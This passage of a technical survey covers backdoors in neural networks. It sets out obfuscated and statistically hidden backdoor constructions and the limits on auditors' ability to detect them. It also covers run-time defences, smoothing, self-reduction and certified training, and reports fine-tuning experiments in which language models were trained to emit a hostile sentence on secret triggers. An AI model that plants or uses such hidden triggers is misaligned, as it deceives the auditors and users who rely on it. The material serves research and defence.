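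The main condition is that honest trainers obfuscate their models too. The researchers argue that companies have reasons to do so, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data. But if honest companies release ordinary weights, an auditor can single out a backdoored network because it is obfuscated, however well the obfuscation hides its contents. Honest trainers must also pad their circuits to the size of backdoored ones, because iO hides the difference between two circuits only if they are the same size.

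Known versions of iO are also far too slow to use on real models. And the theorem does not keep the obfuscated network shallow, so it gives no example in TC0 without further work.

### A backdoor that leaves almost no statistical trace

The cosine and obfuscated backdoors rely on the auditor's limited computing power. Bogdanov and colleagues, whose paper appeared in July 2026, planted a backdoor that even an auditor with unlimited computing power can barely detect. It works in deep networks that meet three conditions:

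- The first layer multiplies the input by a random Gaussian matrix A, which training never changes. The matrix has m rows and n columns with m much smaller than n, so it compresses n input numbers into m.
- The remaining layers, taken together, neither stretch nor shrink distances by more than fixed factors. Training can change them freely within that limit.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

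Random compression is a standard way to shrink data while roughly preserving the distances between points. The second condition is more restrictive. It rules out ordinary ReLU units, which send all negative numbers to 0, but allows "leaky" ones, which multiply negative numbers by a small constant such as 0.01. It also prevents any layer after the first from reducing the number of dimensions, so a classifier with ten outputs usually doesn't qualify. The natural examples are embedding networks, which turn an image into a long vector for other programs to compare.

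The backdoor key is a vector z of n entries, each +1 or −1, for which every entry of Az is extremely small. For any input x, the first layer gives almost the same result for x + z as for x, since A(x + z) = Ax + Az. The later layers can't amplify the difference much, so the final outputs are almost the same too.

The key holder can therefore make a large change to the input while barely changing the output, whereas in the loan example a small change to an application flipped the decision. The vector z changes every coordinate, and adding 50z works nearly as well as adding z. An image could be covered in heavy noise and still match the original. A refused applicant would gain nothing from this, but an approved one could submit altered figures and keep the approval. The key fixes the pattern of the changes, so the applicant couldn't choose freely what to alter.

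### Why the matrix looks honest

Honestly generated matrices also have such vectors. Each entry of Az is normally about √n in size. For n = 100 and m = 10, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible vectors of +1s and −1s, and each has about a 10⁻²¹ chance of bringing all ten entries below 1% of their normal size. A typical honestly generated matrix therefore has more than a billion such vectors, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the best of them. The dishonest trainer avoids the search by generating the matrix and the vector together.

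The dishonest trainer is therefore 20% more likely than the honest one to produce a matrix with 20% more suitable vectors than average. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that nearly all matrices have close to the average number, so the two trainers' distributions of matrices are almost the same.

They measure the difference by total variation distance, which is the largest gap any test, however slow, can achieve between how often it labels backdoored models "backdoored" and how often it labels honest ones that way. They prove that this distance is at most of order √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. Training the remaining layers cannot increase it, because both trainers treat the matrix the same way.

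A fast test comes close to this bound. The auditor adds up the squares of all the entries of A. The sum averages mn for an honest matrix and about mn − m for a backdoored one, because each row of the backdoored matrix has almost no component along z. For n = 1,000,000 and m = 10,000, this test is right about 51.4% of the time.

"Statistically undetectable" is therefore a weaker term here than in cryptography, where the advantage over guessing must be negligible. In this construction, the advantage shrinks only as an inverse polynomial. An auditor with a single model can't do much better than even odds, however much computation they use, but an auditor who received 4,000 independent models from the same trainer could combine the results and be right almost 99% of the time.

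### How much power the key gives

Bogdanov and colleagues define the strength of a backdoor as a ratio. The numerator is the smallest output difference between two distinct inputs that any efficient outsider who has all the weights can achieve. The denominator is the largest difference that the key holder ever gets with z. If the ratio is above 1, the key holder always gets a smaller difference than any efficient outsider can.

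They proved that the strength is at least of order

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β),

where β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. (The exact bound has a slightly higher power of m.) The table sets β and all the unstated constants to 1 and ignores logarithmic factors.

| Inputs n | Rows m | √(m/n) | 2^(n/m) | 2^(n/m) / √(nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 256 | 0.57 | 8 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.22 | 1,000,000 | 470 |
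| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.10 | 10³⁰ | 10²⁵ |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 10³⁰¹ | 10²⁹⁶ |

More compression makes the backdoor both stronger and harder to detect. The figures show only how the bounds grow, because the theorem doesn't give the constants. The logarithmic factor alone would roughly double the 0.10 in the third row. With leaky units that multiply negative numbers by 0.01, each later layer may also reduce the guaranteed strength by a factor of 100.

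The proof that outsiders can't match the key holder supposes that an outsider can find two inputs with nearly equal outputs. The later layers don't shrink distances much, so the first layer must map the two inputs to nearby points. The difference between the inputs is therefore a nonzero vector of small integers that A maps nearly to zero. Earlier work showed that finding such a vector for a Gaussian matrix without a backdoor is as hard as worst-case lattice problems.

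One gap remains, because the outsider attacks a backdoored matrix rather than an honest one. A total variation distance of 0.1 is too large to close it, because an attack that works 1% of the time might work only on backdoored matrices. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore use Rényi divergence, a stricter measure of distance. It implies that an attack that succeeds with probability p on backdoored matrices succeeds with probability about p² on honest ones. If p is 1%, p² is 0.01%, which is still enough to contradict the lattice assumption.

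The paper's main example lets the number of layers grow as n^(1/4), which is too deep for TC0. But depth is a free parameter in the theorem, and if it is fixed, the network consists of a constant number of layers of weighted sums and comparisons. The construction works with polynomially many bits per number, which TC0 allows, so these fixed-depth networks are also in TC0.

In the table's third row, the entries of Az are around 10⁻²⁷, and storing a matrix that precisely takes more than 100 bits per weight, which is more than real hardware typically uses. If the trainer rounded the weights to 24 binary places, rounding errors alone would make each entry of Az about 0.00002. The key holder's output difference would then be about 0.002, while the proof only rules out outsiders getting below about 0.001, again with all constants set to 1. At that precision, the theorem no longer guarantees that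 the key gives any advantage, although the best known attacks do far worse than the key holder.

The researchers tested the idea on a set of small clothing images, using a first layer with 784 inputs and 256 rows. A simple classifier using the network's embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. Backdoored images were much closer to their originals than other images of the same kind of clothing were. However, the theorem guarantees nothing at this size (see the table's first row), and the researchers did not calculate how detectable this backdoor was.

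In a separate test with n = 100 and between 10 and 30 rows, the planted vector gave an Az of length about 10⁻¹⁰, while the best results of three other search methods were between 0.03 and 0.13. Bogdanov and colleagues put the backdoor's strength at roughly a billion, far beyond what the theorem guarantees. But a vector this good almost never exists in an honest matrix of that size, so an auditor with unlimited time could expose the backdoor by searching for one. A backdoored matrix with 30 rows passed a standard test for Gaussian data. The researchers suggest that such backdoors may still be hidden from efficient auditors, but they have not proved it.

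### Undetectable without exclusive control

By this measure, the cosine backdoor of 2022 has a strength below 1. Bogdanov and colleagues report that someone without the key can efficiently find better adversarial examples than the key provides, and they credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation.

A step of length 1 from any input typically shifts each of the network's cosines by about a full turn in one direction or the other. If we average the weighted sum over all such steps, the cosines nearly cancel out, leaving only about e^(−2π²), or three billionths, of the original sum. A sum that starts positive must therefore be negative after many of these steps. If the sum is never very close to zero, as Goldwasser and colleagues assume, an outsider who tries random steps will find one that flips the label in polynomial time. That step has length 1, while the key holder in the earlier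 example had to move the input by 20.

Robust training of the output weights doesn't help, because the cosines cancel regardless of the weights. Cosine networks can be fooled by natural adversarial changes far smaller than the upper limit for classifiers in general, which is about √d, or 1,000 for a million inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues took that limit as the typical size of such changes when they argued that their backdoors need much smaller ones.

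The ReLU version has a similar weakness. With θ = 1 and λ = 2, the key holder triples the average output by moving the input a distance of 2. Anyone can do the same by multiplying the input by 3, which moves it equally far. The key holder's only advantage is changing fewer coordinates.

The undetectability theorem for cosine networks still holds despite this criticism. An efficient auditor who reads every weight can't tell whether the trainer holds a key. But the theorem doesn't guarantee the key holder exclusive control, because a determined outsider can get everything the key provides without it. Small changes to the input can flip the network's decisions whether or not it has a backdoor, so an auditor concerned only with that vulnerability doesn't need to detect one.

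This also limits a broader conclusion that Goldwasser and colleagues drew about certifying robustness. No efficient test could certify robustness if honest training produced a robust classifier and a backdoored one looked the same but had an adversarial example near every input. Cosine networks can't support that argument with white-box access, because the honest ones aren't robust either. Obfuscated networks can, if the original classifier is robust, because finding a trigger then requires forging a signature. The networks of Bogdanov and colleagues support a similar conclusion about colliding inputs, because no efficient auditor can reliably tell whether someone holds a key for producing them, and nobody can produce them without a key.

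All the white-box proofs also need a precise description of what honest training produces. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the 2022 constructions compare a single random layer with a known distribution, whereas the weights of a pretrained model follow no known formula. That paper and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extend the approach to modern image classifiers, but their guarantees are computational or experimental rather than statistical.

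## Catching a trigger at run time and removing a backdoor without finding it

An auditor who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to stop anyone from using one. The undetectability theorems concern an auditor who judges the whole model before seeing any particular input. That task can be very hard even without cryptography. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers triggers that work like a sticker, a patch of fixed pixel values that forces one answer whatever the rest of the image shows. Deciding whether a ReLU network has such a trigger is among the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains NP and that theorists believe is larger.

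The bank in the loan example only needs to decide each application correctly. It can do this without answering that question, either by checking each application as it arrives or by changing how it runs the model.

### A game with one input

In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study catching a trigger at run time as a game between an attacker and a defender. Both know a class of functions from n bits to one bit, such as all threshold circuits of a given depth and size.

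1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from the class.
2. A referee draws a random input x\* from that distribution. This is the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must differ from f at x\*, but it may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The referee flips a coin. On heads, the defender receives f and a fresh random input. On tails, the defender receives f\* and x\*.
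5. The defender says whether the input is a trigger.

The defender has white-box access and can run the function on more inputs drawn from the distribution, but never sees the honest function for comparison. A defender who guesses wins half the time. The question is which classes let a defender win almost always, against every attacker.

The order of the first three steps determines whether defence is possible. For the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one input, an attacker who saw x\* before choosing f could choose f to output 1 at x\* and f\* to output 1 at some other random input. The two functions differ on only two inputs, so f\* is allowed. Whichever way the coin lands, the defender sees a function with its 1 in a random place and an unrelated random input, and can do no better than guess. In effect, the attacker has removed a backdoor from f rather than added one. This attack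 fails if the attacker has to fix f first. With uniformly random inputs, f almost certainly outputs 0 at x\*, so f\* must output 1 there, and the defender can flag any input that produces a 1.

So the attacker resembles a company that has to alter a model for a customer it did not choose. This is the weakest point of the threat model, because real attackers can often pick their own triggers. The positive results below don't cover attackers who do.

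### Defenders with unlimited time

If the defender has unlimited time, the outcome depends almost entirely on a number called the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis). It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. For example, suppose each function takes a single number and outputs 1 if the number is at or above some threshold and 0 otherwise. Any one input can get either output, but no threshold gives 1 to a smaller number and 0 to a larger one, so the VC dimension is 1. The VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters, according to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*.

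Christiano and colleagues proved that for a class of VC dimension d, some defender wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε. They also proved that no defender can guarantee a probability of winning above 1 − (d − 1)ε/2 or one half, whichever is larger. A defender can therefore win almost always if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The defender predicts what the honest function would have output and flags the input if the actual output differs. To make the prediction, it draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs, labels them with the function it received, and trains a new predictor on them. A 1990s algorithm by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth mislabels the next example with probability at most d/m after seeing m − 1 examples. The sample is small enough that, with probability at least 4/5, it contains no input on which f and f\* disagree, in which case the predictor learns only from honest labels.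 The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote, so that predictors trained on clean samples outvote those trained on contaminated ones.

With d = 1,000,000 and ε = 10⁻⁹, each sample has 200 million inputs, each predictor errs at most 0.5% of the time, and the defender wins at least 98.5% of games. If ε is 10⁻⁶ instead, the attacker can keep the defender's odds of winning practically even. The attacker finds a million inputs on which every pattern of outputs is possible, picks a pattern at random, and flips only the output at the trigger. The defender can't detect the flip because the resulting pattern is just as random as the original.

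This implies that a defender with unlimited time can catch a random trigger in a TC0 circuit whenever the disagreement rate is negligible. A circuit described by R bits belongs to a class of at most 2ᴿ functions, so the VC dimension of the class is at most R, which is polynomial for threshold circuits of polynomial size. However, the prediction algorithm takes exponential time.

### Efficient defence without learning

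Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time defender can reach any desired confidence once ε is below some inverse polynomial. Any class with an efficient learner qualifies, because the defender can use that learner in the voting method. If TC0 contains PRFs, it has no efficient learner, so this argument doesn't apply to it. For AC0 with uniformly random inputs, the learner of Linial, Mansour and Nisan gives a quasipolynomial-time defence, provided ε is smaller than the reciprocal of the number of examples the learner needs.

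However, a class can be defended even if it can't be learned efficiently. Suppose the class consists of 2ⁿ random functions that anyone can evaluate by querying a shared random table. No efficient algorithm can learn such a function from examples. But any two of the functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot choose an f\* close to f, and the defender wins by never raising an alarm.

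The defender wins that version rather easily, so Christiano and colleagues also let each function have one exception, an input whose output is specified separately in the function's description. The attacker then always has a legal move, which is to make the trigger the exception. The defender still wins by reading the description and checking whether the input is the exception. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that the same separation holds in the ordinary setting, with a PRF in place of the random table.

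### Hiding the exception

An attacker who can obfuscate programs can hide such an exception. Christiano and colleagues proved that if iO and one-way functions exist, no efficient defender can protect the class of all polynomial-size circuits.

The attack uses a puncturable PRF. The owner of a key K can "puncture" it at an input x\*, which produces a new key that computes the function correctly on every other input. To someone who has only the punctured key, the true output at x\* looks random.

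The tree of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali already has this property. With three-bit inputs, the outputs are the eight leaves of a tree, and each node's string determines the strings below it. To puncture the key at 101, the owner hands out the strings at nodes 0, 11 and 100. These are enough to compute every leaf except 101, and they don't help compute that one. For n-bit inputs, a punctured key has n strings.

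The attacker picks a random key K, and its honest function is the obfuscated program that computes the PRF with K. Once the referee draws x\*, the attacker punctures K at x\* and obfuscates a second program. This program outputs a stored bit on x\*, the opposite of the true output, and uses the punctured key on every other input. The two programs therefore disagree on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs.

The proof goes from what the defender sees on heads to what it sees on tails through two intermediate cases:

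1. The defender sees the honest program and a fresh random input.
2. The defender sees the honest program and x\*. Nothing has changed, because x\* is also a random input that played no part in the choice of K.
3. The defender sees x\* and an obfuscated program with the punctured key and the correct bit stored for x\*. This program behaves exactly like the honest one on every input, so iO hides the switch (if the attacker pads both programs to the same size).
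4. The defender sees x\* and the backdoored program. Only the stored bit has changed. To anyone without K, the correct bit looks like a coin flip, and the opposite of a coin flip is also a coin flip.

No efficient algorithm can distinguish consecutive cases, so none can tell heads from tails with more than negligible advantage. A defender who knew K could compute the true output at x\* and compare it with the model's. Knowing how someone built the model can therefore help even when reading the finished model does not.

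A footnote in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* suggests that the attacker might need only a private puncturable PRF, not obfuscation. The punctured key of such a PRF also hides where the puncture is, unlike that of the tree above. Cryptographers have built private puncturable PRFs from lattice assumptions including LWE, a much safer and more efficient foundation than iO.

All of this assumes an attacker who writes the function directly. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attackers who can only put false labels into the training data. If training on those labels succeeds in planting the trigger rule, then the training procedure is an efficient learner for that rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same procedure and recover the rule. The theorem does not cover how the defender would get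 those examples.

### Reading the path through a decision tree

A decision tree tests one input bit at a time, goes left or right depending on its value, and outputs the value at the leaf it reaches. For polynomial-size trees and uniformly random inputs, Christiano and colleagues found a defence that takes no longer than evaluating the tree once. The defence flags an input if it reaches an unusually deep leaf.

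Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and f and f\* disagree on at most one input in ten billion. The defender flags every input that reaches a leaf at depth 17 or more (not counting repeated tests of the same bit). Fewer than one random input in 100,000 reaches any given leaf that deep, so with at most 1,000 leaves, the defender falsely flags at most 1% of ordinary inputs.

Since the trigger x\* is random, it reaches a leaf at depth 16 or less in the honest tree at least 99% of the time. When it does, any input that matches x\* on every bit either tree tests on the way to its leaf produces the same two outputs as x\*, so the trees disagree on that input too. If the backdoored tree tests k bits of x\*, these inputs make up at least 2^−(16+k) of all inputs. The trees can disagree on at most one input in ten billion, so k must be at least 18, and the defender flags the trigger.

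Christiano and colleagues call this kind of defence mechanistic, because it looks at how the function arrived at its answer and runs it on no other input. They would like similar defences for richer classes, but the obvious generalisation fails. One might look for logic gates whose inputs would be very unusual on random data. Thomas Read found a counterexample, which for four bits compares

f = x₃x₄ and f\* = ((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃,

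where ∨ means OR and writing two terms side by side means AND. Multiplying out f\* gives x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₃x₄, so the two differ only on the input 1110. In the same construction for n bits they also differ on a single input, yet every gate of f\* sees every combination of its inputs at least one eighth of the time. No gate does anything surprising at the trigger. In the multiplied-out version the odd behaviour is obvious, because the term x₁x₂…xₙ₋₁ is almost never 1. A defender might therefore have to rewrite the formula first, and nobody has a general method for that.

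### The open case of shallow circuits

The case that matters most for fixed-depth networks lies between decision trees and general circuits. Christiano and colleagues asked whether circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth, the class NC1, are efficiently defendable. No answer seems to have appeared as of December 2026.

TC0 lies inside NC1, so a defence for NC1 would also protect threshold circuits. The defender would first rewrite the threshold circuit as one of logarithmic depth. For the same reason, a proof that TC0 has no efficient defence would show that NC1 has none either.

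It is unknown whether an efficient defender who reads the weights of a constant-depth threshold circuit (TC0) can always recognise a random trigger. Neither known technique settles the question. The voting method needs an efficient learner. The obfuscation attack needs the obfuscated program itself to be in TC0, so the attacker would have to hide an exception in a constant-depth program. The tree-based puncturable PRF has depth proportional to its input length, and the general theorems about iO don't guarantee that the obfuscated program is shallow.

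Some backdoors in TC0 can still be easy to catch. A defender who recognises a signature backdoor's verifier in the weights can run it on every incoming application and refuse any with a valid signature.

*Safe distillation with a powerful untrusted AI* describes a variant in which the defender can query the honest function during testing and consult an AI that has unlimited computing power but may lie. With this help, a polynomial-time defender can protect all polynomial-size circuits, including those in TC0, against a uniformly random trigger.

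The defender queries the honest function on n³ random inputs. Almost certainly, every function in the class that matches all of those answers is close to the honest one. The defender can't list these functions, but the AI can count them and prove the count in an interactive proof, a dialogue in which a false claim almost always fails. For each new input, the AI must prove that nearly all of these functions agree with the model's output. If it can't, the defender flags the input. When the AI and the model are both honest, the defender falsely flags at most 1% of inputs. The method needs an AI that can do extremely hard computations and stays available after deployment.

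Limited computing power is a separate obstacle for a defender. In 2025 researchers proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no filter with much less computing power than the model can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

### Averaging over noisy inputs

Other remedies don't try to recognise a trigger. The simplest is for the bank to train the model a little further and hope that this erases the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that this can fail completely. They convert any network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that computes the same function but doesn't change under gradient descent. The new network has enough redundancy that altering any single weight leaves its output the same, so every entry of the gradient is zero whatever loss function the bank uses. It is unknown whether the cosine and ReLU backdoors can also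 survive further training.

They had more success with smoothing, which replaces the model's answer on x with its average answer on many noisy copies of x. Let h be a model with outputs between −1 and 1, and let h̃(x) be the average of h(x + t) over Gaussian noise t with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. Then for any two inputs x and y,

|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − y‖,

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them. A trigger much closer to the original input than σ can't change the smoothed answer much. This holds for every h, which is essential because the attacker wrote h. It is also cheap: 200,000 noisy copies give the average to within 0.01, with less than one chance in 10,000 of a larger error, however many coordinates the input has.

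Smoothing reduces accuracy. If the true answer changes by at most L per unit of distance and the inputs are spread evenly over some region, smoothing adds at most 2Lσ√d to the average error, where d is the number of coordinates. For example, with a million coordinates, L = 0.00003, σ = 3.2 and a model whose average error is 0.1, the smoothed model has an average error of at most about 0.3, and no change of length 0.2 or less can move its answer by more than 0.25. But the key in the earlier cosine example has length 20. Protecting against a change that long would take about 100 times as much noise, which would make the error bound too large to be useful.

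For yes-or-no classifiers, the defender can take the majority answer instead of the average. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026) gives a guarantee by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter for this version. If the model gives the majority answer on a fraction p of the noisy copies, that answer stays the same for every input within distance σ · Φ⁻¹(p) of the original. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. With σ = 1, the distance is 2.3 if 99% of the copies agree, but only 0.25 if 60% do.

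Smoothing therefore works only if triggers lie within a limited distance of ordinary inputs and true labels rarely change over that distance. An attacker who knows σ can plant a backdoor that uses larger changes. Goldwasser and colleagues note that an error-correcting code can also make a signature backdoor survive the noise. An attacker targeting one input can corrupt the whole neighbourhood around it, so that nearly all its noisy copies are misclassified too. In a high-dimensional space, that neighbourhood can be such a small part of the space that the model's measured accuracy hardly changes.

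### Removal by asking different questions

Corrupting the model on a neighbourhood of inputs doesn't help the attacker if the defender queries the model on inputs from across the whole space. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, do this with random self-reduction, a technique from the 1980s for correcting programs that give the right answer on most inputs.

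Suppose a calculator adds and subtracts modulo some large number but gets 15% of problems wrong, and you want x + y. You can pick a random number u, use the calculator to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results. Each of the three problems is random, even if x and y are not, so the chance of any error is at most 45%. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. An attacker who rigged the calculator to fail on x + y gains nothing, because you never ask it to add x and y directly.

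The same idea works for polynomials modulo a prime. Suppose the true labels are x₁x₂ + 3 modulo 11 and the defender wants the label at (2, 5), where the model may have a backdoor. The defender picks a random direction, say (1, 3), and asks the model about three points along it:

| Steps from (2, 5) | Point modulo 11 | True label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 8) | 5 |
| 2 | (4, 0) | 3 |
| 3 | (5, 3) | 7 |

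Along any line, the labels follow a polynomial of degree at most two, so three values determine the rest. The value at step 0 is 3·5 − 3·3 + 7 = 13, or 2 modulo 11, which is the correct label at (2, 5). Each of the three points is uniformly random on its own, so if the model is wrong on at most one input in nine, all three answers are right with probability at least 2/3. Repeating this on new random lines and taking the majority answer makes an error much less likely. Learning a degree-two polynomial in 1,000 variables from scratch requires finding about 500,000 coefficients, but this correction still takes only three queries per attempt.

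With real-valued inputs, evenly spaced points on a line don't look like ordinary data and may fall outside the valid region. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead choose two points on a line through the input so that each, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over the region. If the true labels are close to a linear function, the defender can estimate the input's label by drawing a straight line through the model's answers at the two points and extending it to the input. The defender repeats this and takes the median estimate. The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of coordinates n, and the defender needs no new training data.

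However, this method magnifies errors by a factor of about 20n. In a ball with 1,000 dimensions and radius 1, a random point typically lies within about 0.001 of the surface. If the input is at the centre, the two points are very close together compared with their distance from it, so extending the line magnifies any error. To get within 0.1 of the right answer in this example, the model has to be accurate to within 0.000005 on most inputs. If the noise in the true labels isn't malicious, a refined method reduces the factor to about n^0.9 and stops the attacker from pushing the average answer up or down.

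The defender can also clean the whole model at once if the inputs are uniformly random bits and the true labels are close to a function whose nonzero Fourier coefficients all have size at least τ, as in shallow decision trees. When the model's average squared error is small compared with τ², each of these coefficients still has size at least τ/2 in the model, whatever the attacker did. The defender finds the matching parities by querying the model with the Goldreich-Levin algorithm, then estimates the coefficients again from trustworthy examples, so the attacker has practically no influence on the result.

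In all these methods, the defender ends up with practically the same answers whichever accurate model the attacker supplied. This removes even backdoors that no auditor could detect by reading the weights, because the defender never reads them. The model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with fresh examples. The stronger assumptions are that the true labels have a known structure and that the attacker does not control the data.

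Labels in TC0 need not have any such structure. Suppose they come from a PRF and the model is right everywhere except at one random input. To restore the correct label there, a black-box defender would have to work it out from the labels of other inputs, which the security of the PRF rules out. The model's answer at that input doesn't help, because the defender can't know whether to trust it. *Backdoors in ML* (Vafa, 2026) lists as an open question whether natural language has any useful self-reduction.

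### Supervising the training

A client can also try to prevent the backdoor. Cryptographic methods let a trainer prove that it ran an agreed algorithm on agreed data. The proof can be short and quick to check, and it need not reveal the trainer's secrets. Alternatively, the client and the trainer can use secure two-party computation to train the model jointly without showing each other their data.

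To rule out the cosine backdoor, the client also needs certified random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues give three ways to get them. The client can supply them, the trainer can prove that it drew them correctly, or a group of servers can generate them together. In a simple version of the group method, each server commits to a secret random string, which it can't change later. The servers then reveal their strings and combine them with XOR. If no server drops out, the result is random as long as at least one server is honest.

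Certified randomness also stops the trainer in Bogdanov and colleagues' construction from generating the matrix and key together, so the trainer has to search for a key like everyone else. If the proof covers every step up to the finished model, it also prevents anyone from adding a hidden branch before obfuscation.

This remedy requires a standard training procedure that the client can specify in advance, so it suits a client who is only renting computing power but not one who relies on the trainer's expertise to choose the method. The training data must also be free of poisoned examples, because a proof that the training was done correctly is valid even if the data was poisoned. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and Vafa judged in April 2026 that the technology was still far from practical for large models.

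## Whether ordinary training can produce such networks

Certified random numbers and proofs of training protect a client from a trainer who tampers with the procedure. But most networks get their weights from gradient descent on data, and the theorems about hard networks don't establish whether gradient descent would produce one. The answer depends largely on how the hardness gets into the network. Training on labels can't introduce a condition that is hard to learn, although random starting weights can introduce a different kind of hardness. For structures that training builds by itself, researchers so far have only small experiments and analogies.

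### What labels can install

Suppose an attacker wants a model to misbehave on every input that meets a secret condition V. These inputs are called triggers, and V(x) is 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. Kaneko calls an attack poisoning-based if V influences training only through the labels. The attacker draws inputs from some distribution, labels each one with V(x), and gives the sample S to a training procedure, Train. The architecture, the starting weights and the random choices don't depend on V. The attacker may choose the distribution with V in mind, for example so that half of the inputs are triggers, but the attack has to work on new inputs from the same distribution.

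Let B(M, x) be a quick test of whether model M misbehaves on x, such as checking for a fixed reply. Suppose the finished model stays silent on a fraction ε₁ of triggers and fires on a fraction ε₀ of other inputs. Kaneko's lemma states that such an attack is itself a learner for V. To prove it, define

h(x) = B(Train(S), x).

Computing h takes polynomial time because Train and B do. It depends on V only through the labelled examples in S, which is all that a learner gets. And h is wrong exactly when the model fires wrongly or fails to fire, so its error rate is

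ε₁ · Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ · Pr[V(x) = 0],

which is never more than the larger of ε₁ and ε₀.

No attacker can therefore use labels to install a condition that no efficient algorithm can learn. If V were a weak PRF, an attack with error rates of 10% would predict it with 90% accuracy, but no efficient algorithm can predict a weak PRF with accuracy noticeably above 50%. Even without an attacker, training on random input-output pairs from a PRF can't produce a network that computes the function on new inputs. Some conditions might be too hard to learn even if PRFs did not exist, because it is still unknown whether breaking PRFs would make learning easy, according to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026).

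However, training data can include intermediate values as well as final answers. A network trained on the values after each round of the AES cipher would only have to learn one fairly simple step at a time. But the values before and after a single round are enough to work out the key, so anyone who kept the data could compute the function too.

### Limits of the lemma

The lemma extends to any data that an attacker could efficiently compute from labelled examples, such as preference pairs for training chat models. It doesn't cover attackers who optimise the training inputs against a secret key, choose the random numbers or write the weights directly. Every cryptographic backdoor in the earlier sections depends on rigged random numbers or on a network that the attacker wrote or altered directly.

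Kaneko concludes that defenders can recover the condition by running Train on their own labelled examples, but this is less useful than it sounds. To find examples of triggers, they would have to try to provoke the model or analyse past attacks. A defender who can compute B could also skip the learning, run the suspect model on an input and see whether the backdoor fires.

Recognising triggers is also different from making them. With some signature schemes, anyone can work out the public key from a few signed messages. A training procedure designed for the purpose could therefore learn to recognise valid signatures from labelled examples, although gradient descent would be unlikely to find the rule. A defender could also learn to recognise and reject these signatures, but only the attacker could produce new ones. The lemma therefore still allows triggers that defenders can't forge, even though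 it rules out a trigger condition that they can't recover from examples.

### One rule with two kinds of key

To test the lemma, Kaneko fine-tuned four instruction-tuned language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Each input was a list x of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. The attacker trained the model to reply with a fixed hostile sentence whenever

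⟨w, x⟩ modulo 1,024 ≥ 512,

where w is a secret key.

A sparse key has a single 1 and fifteen zeros, so an input is a trigger if the number in one secret position is at least 512. A learner can find that position by checking all 16. A dense key has 16 random entries and is harder to recover, because recovering it is an instance of learning with rounding. For example, with the two-entry key (3, 700), the input (100, 5) gives 3,800, which is 728 modulo 1,024, so it is a trigger. Raising the second number to 6 gives 4,500, which is 404 modulo 1,024, so the input is no longer a trigger.

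The defender fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model on the same number of labelled examples, training it to answer yes or no when asked whether an input was a trigger. The table gives the range of accuracy on new inputs across the four models. Guessing would score 50%.

| Triggers in training | Sparse key, attacker | Sparse key, defender | Dense key, attacker | Dense key, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
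| 10 | 49–52% | 48–54% | 49–51% | 49–51% |
| 100 | 53–62% | 51–59% | 48–51% | 49–51% |
| 1,000 | 68–83% | 67–79% | 49–52% | 50–52% |
| 10,000 | 86–94% | 85–93% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the dense key, the attacker's models still reached 82–87% on their training examples. They had memorised many labels without learning a rule that worked on new inputs. Llama, for instance, fired on 30% of new triggers and on 30% of everything else.

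Both keys were secret, so secrecy alone doesn't make a condition hard to learn. But the experiment is weak evidence about cryptographic hardness, because 16 dimensions are far too few for learning with rounding to be secure. Kaneko attributes the failure to gradient descent, which does badly on large families of nearly uncorrelated functions. It fails on hidden parities for the same reason, although Gaussian elimination solves those easily. Gradient descent therefore seems likely to fail on functions that are far from cryptographically hard to learn.

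In a second experiment, the condition was that k particular strings all appear in a text, with k between 1 and 10. Kaneko tried six sample sizes from 30 to 10,000 and recorded how many examples the attacker and defender each needed for 95% accuracy. Their medians were either the same or one sample size apart. Kaneko then took away the defender's labels and had it search the backdoored model for likely triggers with an existing method called Piccolo. For this kind of backdoor, finding examples was harder than learning from them. The defender needed no more examples than before with one or two strings and about one sample size more with three to eight, but with ten strings most runs failed to reach 95%.

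Three published attacks, with triggers based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics, gave a similar result. The attacker's average accuracy was between 79% and 90%, and the defender's between 80% and 88%.

If training gets a network to fit a million one-bit labels from a PRF perfectly, the network is still hard to compress, for the same reason that a stored table of PRF values is. But this memorisation doesn't make the labels any harder to predict for someone who can run the network.

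### Hardness in the starting weights

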